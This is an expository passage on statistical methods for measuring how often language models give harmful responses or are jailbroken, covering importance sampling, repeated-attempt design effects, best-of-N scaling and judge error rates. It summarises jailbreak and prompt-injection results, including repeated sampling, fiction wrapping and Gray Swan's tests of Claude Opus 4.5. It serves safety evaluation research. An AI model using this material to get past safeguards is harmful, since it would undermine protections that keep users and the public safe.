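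Importance sampling can reduce the number of attempts. Instead of sampling from the real system, researchers sample from an altered version, called a proposal, in which successes are common. They then weight each success to undo the alteration. If p(x) is the probability of an outcome x in the real system and q(x) is its probability under the proposal, the estimate from n draws is

(1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

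where h(x) is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives a harmful response 0.1% of the time, and an altered version makes every harmful response exactly 500 times as likely. Half of the draws are then harmful, each has a weight of 1/500, and the estimate averages 0.1%. With 100 draws, its relative standard error is 10%. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 attempts to match that.

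The method works much worse if the proposal makes some harmful responses far more likely than others. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose the real model produces two kinds of harmful response equally often, but the proposal rarely produces one of them. Most runs contain no responses of that kind, so they estimate about half the true rate. Very occasionally a run includes one, with an enormous weight, and its estimate is far too high. The estimate is still correct on average, but most runs come out too low, and their weights look stable enough to make the result seem reliable.

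Finding no harmful outputs is also weaker evidence when sampling from a proposal distribution than when sampling directly from the real model. In that case, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the proposal's rate of harmful outputs, but not on the real model's.

### Tests on small models with known probabilities

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, measured the errors of several methods for estimating how often a particular token is a model's top prediction. They tested three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, using eight ways of generating random inputs. For each model and input type, they ran 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) to find the true probabilities, then usually picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each method had a budget of about 65,000 model calls, too few for most of these tokens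 to come up even once in direct sampling.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. One changed the probabilities of the tokens at each position separately, favouring those that raised the target token's score. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, with a search step adapted from the GCG jailbreak attack. A third method split each of the model's internal activations into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones without searching for inputs. The third method is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

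The table converts Wu and Hilton's average squared errors on a logarithmic scale into typical error factors. A factor of 5 means estimates were typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal curve fitted to the model's scores | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
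| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate method for every model, but these errors are probably smaller than those a tester would get in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A tester with a real model wouldn't have those probabilities.

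Importance sampling also has to find some successes. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. For this reason, they remain interested in activation-based methods despite the results.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark without the adjustment and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero. The paper proposed a form of multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one activation in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, then one in a million reaches the sixth, though no single step is rare. The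 method samples activations from a fitted distribution, so a poor fit limits the accuracy of its estimates.

The best method depended on how the scoring weighted errors. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting was usually the most accurate. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer claiming that a model is robust has good reason to prefer overestimates.

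### Tests on harmful responses

The small-model experiments used random inputs and a single output token. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead fixed the request and estimated how often a model's randomly sampled responses would be harmful. They tested five open-weight models on the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without jailbreaks. They built a proposal distribution by adding a vector to each model's activations to make it less likely to refuse. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they also mixed in the original model's predictions or switched back to the original model partway through a response.

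With 1,000 draws per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling. However, they left out requests with no harmful responses in the 10,000 samples, so the comparison can't confirm the lowest estimates. Even for a request with ten harmful responses in 10,000, the 95% interval for the harmful response rate is 0.05% to 0.18%.

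They also had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 was 5 × 10^−12, but it was 0.15% for the most harmful rewrite. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

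Yang and colleagues estimated much lower probabilities. Their method retrains the model's weights to make the rare event more common, using a related signal that the model can learn from before the event has occurred. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be how likely it is to issue the delete command. Angell and colleagues' approach, by contrast, needs examples of the behaviour to build the proposal.

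The method was tested on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, using more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10^−9. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between 10^−7 and 10^−9, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. On GPT-2, with 128 draws per estimate and events rarer than 10^−7, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 10^−6 from one of 10^−9, but not to show that one model is twice as robust as another.

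### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Another approach is to measure the riskiest requests in a small test and forecast how much worse the riskiest request in a larger set would be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. Two requests that each failed on their only attempt can have very different elicitation probabilities, so a test with no successes may still contain information about risk.

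They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggest that among the highest scores, the share S of requests scoring above ψ roughly follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score to expect from the riskiest of n requests, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

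When elicitation probabilities are written as powers of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink to about 2.7 for one request in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. An exponent of 1.8 is a probability of about 1.7%. This forecast is sensitive to errors in the starting values. If the second starting value had been 3 × 10^−5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast would be about 0.27%.

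Jones and colleagues tested the method by having a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate from the model's token probabilities but excludes other harmful answers.

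The extrapolated forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, although 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the requests, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for extrapolation. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, full responses were sampled and checked for a keyword specific to each substance. In that experiment, the forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

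Testers need to sample 100 or more full responses to each request to measure its elicitation probability, which takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling to reduce the compute needed, and Angell and colleagues later combined the two approaches. They used their estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and found the predictions reliable.

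Both papers drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source. Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets and did not study changes in the kind of request. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their requests to the model, in which case the highest elicitation probabilities could rise faster than the line predicts.

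## Repeated attempts and dependence between them

The sample sizes above assume independent attempts, but many testers try the same request many times, because another attempt takes only compute while another good request takes human work. Suppose they try each of the 100 requests in the running example 100 times, and none of the 10,000 attempts succeeds against model A. The rule of three would put the upper bound on A's true rate at 0.03%, a hundred times lower than with one attempt per request.

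The 10,000 attempts are not independent, because requests differ in difficulty. A model may fairly often write a phishing email but never explain how to make a nerve agent. If 20 attempts on a request have failed, the next one will probably fail too, so it adds little information. In the extreme case, each request either always succeeds or always fails. One attempt per request is then enough, and the 10,000 attempts provide no more information than 100.

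### The design effect

Give each request its own success probability pᵢ, and let p be the average over the population of requests. The within-request correlation ρ measures how much the requests differ:

ρ = Var(pᵢ) / [p (1 − p)]

The intraclass correlation is 0 if all requests are equally hard and 1 if each request always succeeds or always fails. It equals the ordinary correlation between the results of two attempts on the same randomly drawn request.

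With n requests and m attempts on each, chance affects both which requests the testers draw and which attempts succeed. The variance of the overall rate is the sum of these two parts:

Var(pᵢ) / n + [average of pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)] / (nm)

Replacing Var(pᵢ) with ρ p (1 − p) and simplifying gives

[p (1 − p) / (nm)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The expression in the left-hand brackets is the variance for nm independent attempts. Statisticians call 1 + (m − 1)ρ the design effect. Dividing the number of attempts by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information.

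| ρ | Design effect, 100 attempts per request | Effective sample size, 100 requests × 100 attempts | Effective sample size, 100 requests × 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 5,025 | 917 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 917 | 526 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 198 | 182 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed n/ρ, however many attempts the testers make. With 100 requests and ρ = 0.5, going from 10 to 100 attempts per request raises it only from 182 to 198. Adding requests works much better, since 10,000 requests with one attempt each have an effective sample size of 10,000 whatever ρ is.

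Correlations of this size occur in practice. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tried 159 HarmBench requests with three jailbreak methods and fitted a distribution to the requests' success probabilities. Their fits imply values of ρ between about 0.06 and 0.63, depending on the attack, the model and the judge. The average success rate per attempt was at least about 3% in every case, so these values may not apply to models with much lower rates.

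The design effect also applies when testers combine each request with many jailbreaks. *The Art of the Jailbreak* combined 125 requests with 912 jailbreaks to produce 114,000 attacked prompts. At ρ = 0.1, these have an effective sample size of only about 1,240. The true figure is probably lower, because reusing the same jailbreaks across requests makes attempts on different requests dependent too.

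### No successes in 10,000 attempts

To estimate ρ, testers compare the success rates of different requests. If all 10,000 attempts fail, every observed rate is zero. The requests may all be equally hard, or rare requests that always succeed may be missing from the sample. Testers can't tell from the data which is true, so the upper bound on the average rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to about 3%.

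Even if ρ were known, it would not determine the bound, because the design effect describes only the variance of the measured rate, while the probability of observing no successes depends on the whole distribution of success probabilities.

| ρ | 3 / effective sample size | Bound if the success probabilities follow a beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 0.33% | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.58% |
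| 1 | 3% | 2.95% |

The middle column roughly fits a population in which most requests never succeed and a few succeed with probability ρ. A beta distribution with the same average and ρ contains more requests that would succeed at least once in 100 attempts than this population does. Observing zero successes is then less likely, so the bound is lower.

Testers can avoid guessing ρ by treating each request as one trial, which succeeds if any of its 100 attempts succeeds. None of the 100 trials succeeded, so the exact method gives an upper bound of 2.95% on the share of requests that would succeed within 100 attempts. A request's chance of success on one attempt can't exceed its chance within 100, so the average success rate per attempt is also at most 2.95%.

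The 0.03% bound is still valid if the claim covers only these 100 requests and attempts on the same request differ only by independent random sampling. The chance that all 10,000 attempts fail is then at most (1 − p)^10,000, where p is the average success rate over the 100 requests, however much the rate varies between requests. The bound rises towards 3% only when the claim covers requests that the testers didn't try.

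### Clustered standard errors and hierarchical models

A common correction for repeated attempts is the clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for benchmarks with groups of related questions. Bowyer and colleagues give the formula as

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ) )

where N is the total number of attempts, each y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and ȳ is the overall rate. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different attempts on the same request. Pairs with the same result increase the standard error, and pairs with different results reduce it.

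The correction works when the data contain enough successes to detect clustering. If 100 of 10,000 attempts succeed and all 100 are on one request, the ordinary standard error is 0.1 percentage points and the clustered one is 1.0. If no attempts succeed, every term is zero, so the clustered standard error is zero. With a single success, the two standard errors are almost the same, because one success isn't enough to tell whether successes cluster.

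Bowyer and colleagues instead propose a hierarchical Bayesian model. Each request's success probability comes from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, where θ is the average success rate and d controls how similar the requests are. The prior is uniform on θ and Gamma(1, 1) on d. In this model ρ equals 1/(1 + d), so the prior on d is also a prior on ρ. To fit the model, they draw many pairs of θ and d from the priors and weight each pair by how well it predicts the observed counts.

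This prior gives a 63% chance that ρ is above 0.5 and about a 1 in 8,000 chance that it is below 0.1. For 100 requests with 100 failed attempts each, the model's one-sided 95% upper limit on the average rate is about 1.6%. The limit is conservative because the prior favours strong correlation. An analyst who assumed ρ was small could get a limit close to 0.03% from the same data.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the hierarchical model on simulated groups of related questions, in samples of 3 to 100. They compared it with ordinary and clustered normal intervals, and with bootstrap, Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and simple Bayesian intervals. Only the hierarchical model had the right coverage at every sample size. As in their experiment on independent questions, the simulated data came from the distributions that the Bayesian method assumes, and few of the average rates were near zero.

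### The k-attempt rate

A rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. Researchers therefore often report a k-attempt rate, the share of requests on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same success probability p and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

k-attempt rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The ratio between two models' attack success rates then depends on k. The next table compares a model whose true rate is 0.1% per attempt with one whose rate is 1%.

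| Attempts per request | Model at 0.1% | Model at 1% | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 9.6 | 8.6 points |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 6.7 | 53.9 points |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | nearly 100% | 1.6 | 36.8 points |

Every row compares the same two models, but a developer could truthfully describe the more robust one as ten times better or 1.6 times better, depending on k. A ratio of k-attempt rates therefore means little unless the developer also reports k.

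A model can show no successes after one attempt per request and still have a high success rate after many. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B without any jailbreak. One response to each produced no successes, which puts an upper bound of 5.8% on the success rate per attempt. When they sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request, a language-model judge found at least one success on 50% of the requests. If attempts were independent and all had the same success rate, a rate of 0.69% would produce that result, and 50 single attempts would have a 71% chance of producing no successes.

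The true 100-attempt rate may be somewhat lower than 50%, because a judge's false positives also accumulate over attempts. The researchers estimated it at about 42% from an informal manual check.

### Testing the formula on Claude Opus 4.5

Published results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how inaccurate the formula can be. Anthropic's system card for the model describes a prompt-injection test in which the security firm Gray Swan measured attack success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Gray Swan collected the attacks from a competition among expert red-teamers and kept those that had worked against several models. The system card charts the results, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the numbers.

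| Attempts | Reported rate | Formula, using 4.7% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is nearly right at 10 attempts but predicts almost certain success at 100, when more than a third of the targets have still not been jailbroken. Under the same formula, a success rate of 33.6% after 10 attempts implies a constant 4.0% per attempt, while 63% after 100 implies only 1.0%.

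Variation between targets can explain the fall. Attacks break the easiest targets in the first few attempts, so the remaining targets are harder on average and the next attempt is less likely to succeed. The k-attempt success rate for a mixed population is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k across targets, where pᵢ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds on target i. For k > 1, the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so this average is below the value for the average p unless all the targets are equally hard.

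A simple mixture fits the reported numbers well. If attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time on 63% of the targets and never on the rest, the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Three numbers are too few to establish that this mixture is correct. Similarities between the attacks could also contribute to the pattern, since several may exploit the same weakness.

The same system card includes tests with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks based on earlier attempts. These are the results for coding environments:

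| Model | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | Formula for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% | nearly 100% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard thinking | 29.9% | 87.5% | nearly 100% |

The attacker succeeds much less often here than predicted by a formula that assumes a constant success rate. Learning from failures should make it succeed more often than predicted, so differences between scenarios must outweigh the learning. The table also shows that the measured ratios between models' success rates shrink with more attempts. With extended thinking, Sonnet's rate is 59 times Opus's after one attempt but only seven times after 200. The formula can come closer when rates are low and attempts are few. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt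 Injection* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5's rate as 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, where the formula predicts 3.0%.

In Shade's computer-use test, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had a success rate of 0.0% after both 1 and 200 attempts. With standard thinking and no added safeguards, the rates were 0.71% and 28.6%. All the nonzero 200-attempt rates are multiples of one-fourteenth, so the test probably had 14 scenarios and 2,800 attempts per model. Zero successes would then give an upper bound of about 0.11% if the attempts are independent, but 19% if each scenario counts as one trial.

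Whether extended thinking made a significant difference also depends on what counts as a trial. If the one-attempt rates are averages over all 2,800 attempts, the comparison is 0 successes against about 20, which would be very strong evidence if the attempts were independent. If each scenario counts as one trial, the comparison is 0 of 14 against 4 of 14, and the exact McNemar p-value is 0.125. Anthropic described the test as fully saturated and said it would develop stronger attacks.

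### Predicting many attempts from a few

Since a single average can't predict the k-attempt rate, Feng and colleagues estimate the whole distribution of success probabilities. Their method, SABER, assumes that this is a Beta(α, β) distribution and that attempts on the same request are otherwise independent. The share of requests that survive N attempts is then

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

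where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractional numbers. For large N this is approximately

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The parameter α therefore controls how quickly repeated attempts reduce the share of requests for which every attempt has failed. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies this share by 10^(−α). At α = 0.37, for example, 43% of the remaining requests are still unsuccessful after the next tenfold increase, compared with 69% at α = 0.16.

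SABER works in three steps:

1. Make n attempts on each request and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most probable.
3. Start from the observed n-attempt rate and extend it to N attempts using α.

The last step uses the formula

predicted N-attempt rate = 1 − (1 − n-attempt rate) × (n/N)^α

If attacks succeed on 75% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.37, then all 1,000 attempts should fail on about 11% of requests (25% × 0.43).

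Differences in α can also explain why attacks change rank as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini against ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, and against an attack that randomly scrambles and recapitalises the prompt. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate after one attempt, but the random attack, which had the higher α, had overtaken it by 15. After 1,000 attempts, the rates were 75% for ADV-LLM and 93% for the random attack.

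To validate SABER, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each request for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They then predicted the 1,000-attempt success rate from samples of 100 attempts per request. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for the baseline method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, the baseline estimates p as zero and so predicts no success in 1,000 attempts either.

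The beta distribution passed Feng and colleagues' goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations. They attribute the other three results to borderline p-values or to too many requests with success rates near 0% or 100%. SABER's prediction was too low in nine combinations and too high in two. The largest error was six points, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues list this tendency to underestimate as a problem for future work.

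These results provide little evidence about very robust models, because all 12 true rates at 1,000 attempts were between 72% and 100%. SABER also gives no useful estimate when every attempt fails, because the best-fitting α shrinks to zero and the predicted rate is then 0% for any number of attempts.

Feng and colleagues also studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among requests. One attempt per request is best for estimating an average rate, but it can't be used to measure how requests differ. In simulations with 10,000 total attempts, they estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

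### Requests that never succeed

SABER's beta distribution assigns no probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so SABER predicts that every request will eventually succeed if the attacker makes enough attempts. But some requests may never succeed under a given attack, for instance because a filter always blocks them.

Feng and colleagues describe an extension for this case. A share π of requests never succeeds, and the rest follow a beta distribution, so

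N-attempt rate ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α))

The rate then levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%.

For Opus 4.5, a beta distribution that matches the reported success rates at 1 and 10 attempts predicts about 85% at 100, well above the reported 63%. A beta distribution that matches the rates at 1 and 100 attempts predicts about 28% at 10, below the reported 33.6%, and 84% at 1,000. The mixture with unbreakable targets fits all three reported rates closely and still predicts 63% at 1,000 attempts.

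*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* finds more generally that the safest prompts determine how the attack success rate grows when k is large. If some prompts come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, the share of prompts that have not yet failed after k attempts falls slowly, as a power of k, as SABER assumes. If even the safest prompts have some minimum chance of failing, that share falls exponentially. In the paper's experiments, the decline shifted towards exponential when attackers added adversarial text to prompts for weaker models, such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while GPT-Turbo-4.5 kept the slower power-law decline under attack.

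When the success rate is near zero, almost all requests have no observed successes, so there is very little evidence about which pattern applies. Suppose attacks succeed on three of 100 requests within 100 attempts, once on each. If only those three requests can succeed, the rate after 10,000 attempts will still be 3%. If all 100 are equally vulnerable, the chance that 100 attempts on a request all fail is 97%, and the chance that 10,000 all fail is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so the rate after 10,000 attempts will be about 95%. A beta distribution can give predictions between these extremes, but they depend mostly on the choice of distribution.

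### One attempt against the best of 392

Giving attacks different numbers of attempts can also distort a comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that compared GCG, the suffix search described earlier, with Generation Exploitation on Llama 2 13B-Chat. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and samples responses under different generation settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The paper reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

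The two rates measured different things. For GCG, the researchers ran 500 search steps per request and then sampled one response. For Generation Exploitation, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and counted the request as a success if the highest-scoring response was harmful. A request with only a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392:

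1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, by testing 392 of the suffixes from its 500 search steps.

They then ran an experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. They used the same 100 prompts as the original paper on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, and sampled 49 responses per prompt under each of the 49 settings. The 49-attempt rate rose with temperature because some prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Many other prompts became less likely to succeed, which offset those gains, so the one-attempt rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures.

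Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of 160 unmodified prompts from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature, and at least one response was a success for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with about 50 attempts, though a different judge scored the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting the best of k attempts for a new jailbreak also report the result of repeating the plain request k times.

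Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts could reverse a ranking. In their first test on Vicuna-7B, DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, succeeded on 32% of 50 requests with one response each. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64%, but it could draw up to 25 responses per request. When they allowed each attack at most five, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. They recommend plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, which would show where the ranking of two attacks or two models reverses.

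## How judge errors distort rates near zero

The calculations so far have treated every success the judge reports as real. But when nearly every attack fails, a judge that mislabels even 1% of the failures can report more false successes than real ones.

### The misclassification formula

Suppose a model's true attack success rate is α. A judge can report a success in two ways. With probability α the response is harmful, and the judge recognises it at its true-positive rate, TPR. With probability 1 − α the response is harmless, and the judge flags it anyway at its false-positive rate, FPR. Chouldechova and colleagues add the two together:

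expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

As α approaches zero, the first term disappears and the second approaches the FPR. Even a model that never gives a harmful response has an expected ASR equal to the judge's FPR.

The next table assumes a judge that recognises 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| True rate | Real successes flagged | False successes | Apparent ASR | Share of apparent successes that are false |
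|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 1.00% | 1.09% | 92% |
| 1% | 0.90% | 0.99% | 1.89% | 52% |
| 10% | 9.00% | 0.90% | 9.90% | 9% |

True rates of 0.1% and 1% appear as about 1.1% and 1.9%, so a tenfold difference shrinks to 1.7-fold. A larger test doesn't help, because it only measures the two distorted rates more precisely. Measured rates of zero also become rare. With this judge, a perfectly robust model would have no apparent violations on the 264 requests of the MLCommons benchmark only 7% of the time.

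For responses that are hard to label, an FPR of 1% is optimistic. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels on two sets of responses. JADES, a judge that splits each request into smaller questions and scores the response on each, had the lowest FPR on both sets, at 5.8% and 3.9%. However, the 3.9% set contains no refusals. A robust model mostly refuses, and plain refusals are easier to label, so a judge's FPR on that model's responses may be much lower.

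A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its false positive rate. On the set without refusals, the judge from JailbreakBench agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of responses, but its precision and F1 score imply that it wrongly flagged about 30 of the 257 harmless responses, or 12%. Accuracy can also hide missed attacks. If a model's true attack success rate is 1%, a judge that never flags anything is 99% accurate but misses every successful attack.

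### False differences between equally robust models

The judge's FPR can also differ between models. Suppose A and B both have a true rate of 0.1%, and the judge correctly flags 90% of harmful responses from either. It wrongly flags 0.5% of A's harmless responses but 3% of B's, perhaps because B discusses the topic at length while refusing. A's expected ASR is then 0.6% and B's is 3.1%, so B looks five times as easy to jailbreak. With 1,000 attempts on each model, the judge would report about 6 successes against A and 31 against B, and Fisher's test would give a p-value below 0.001. This significant difference would come from the judge's false positives, since the models' true rates are equal.

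In an example with higher rates from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply FPRs of 16% and 30%. With the same FPRs, one system would appear almost twice as vulnerable as the other even if neither were ever jailbroken.

A judge's error rate can vary by model in real tests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who found that two kinds of judge often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Error rates can also vary by jailbreak. For example, a suffix of meaningless characters may make a model produce nonsense, which some judges count as a success. In one study, the judge flagged responses that contained only markers for unknown text or the end of the output.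 Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and each jailbreak.

Arawjo warns researchers never to run significance tests on raw judge scores, even if the judge agrees closely with people. In the example above, the judge labels 97% of B's responses correctly, but its errors still create a false difference. In the running example, a 3% false positive rate on B's responses could explain all three apparent successes. A person could check this by reading those three responses.

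### When the judge misses real successes

A judge can also miss harmful responses, which makes an observed zero less reassuring. The apparent rate is at least TPR × α, whatever the FPR. If the data rule out apparent rates above some upper bound, the true rate can be as high as

upper bound on the apparent rate / TPR

Model A had no apparent successes in 100 attempts, so the upper bound on its apparent rate is 2.95%. If the judge misses half of all real successes, the upper bound on the true rate doubles to 5.9%.

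Some judges miss far more than half of harmful responses. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses from the validation set of HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark. Three annotators labelled each response, and by majority vote 45% were harmful. One judge was HarmBench's fine-tuned classifier, and the others were general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. Their recall (the TPR) ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Gao's precision and recall figures imply the FPRs and apparent ASRs below.

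| Judge | Recall | FPR | Apparent ASR on the 596 responses | Upper bound on the true rate after 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.97 | 16% | 53% | 3.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.65 | 13% | 36% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17 | 0.9% | 8% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.06 | 0.6% | 3% | 50% |

Qwen2.5-3B labeled only 3% of these responses as successful attacks. If it labeled none of A's 100 responses as successful, A's true rate could still be 50%.

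Gao tested only small open models as language-model judges and did not tune their prompts, so better judges may miss much less. The study's only dataset was built to validate the HarmBench classifier and may favour it. The style of the responses could make a larger difference. When Gao added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses that the language-model judges had caught, the judges changed their verdict on 39% to 88% of them. A model that apologises before complying could therefore appear robust.

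Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, built a newer judge from GPT-5.4-mini that did better. On 600 jailbreak attempts against four commercial models, it missed 58 of the 246 real successes (24%) and wrongly flagged 8 of the 354 failures (2.3%). At 76% recall, finding 0 successes in 100 attempts gives an upper bound of 3.9% on the true success rate.

Whether a judge's false positives or false negatives matter more depends on the claim. *JailbreakBench* (2024) chose its judge partly for a low false positive rate and accepted that this might lower the measured success rates. That is a cautious choice for researchers who claim that an attack works, but a developer who claims that a model is robust would be more cautious to use a judge that misses very few successful attacks.

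### When judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the choice of judge can change a result. They tried eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 requests, and scored the results in three ways:

- Keyword matching counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success.
- A fine-tuned classifier, trained on human preferences between answers, gave each response a risk score.
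- Qwen3-30B, a language model, scored whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

Each attack produced 150 results, one for each combination of request and model.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 144 (96.0%) | 94 (62.7%) | 4 (2.7%) |
| DeepInception | 99 (66.0%) | 0 (0%) | 56 (37.3%) |

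The translation attack ranked first of eight under keyword matching and last under the Qwen3 judge. The classifier reported no successes for DeepInception, the fiction-based attack.

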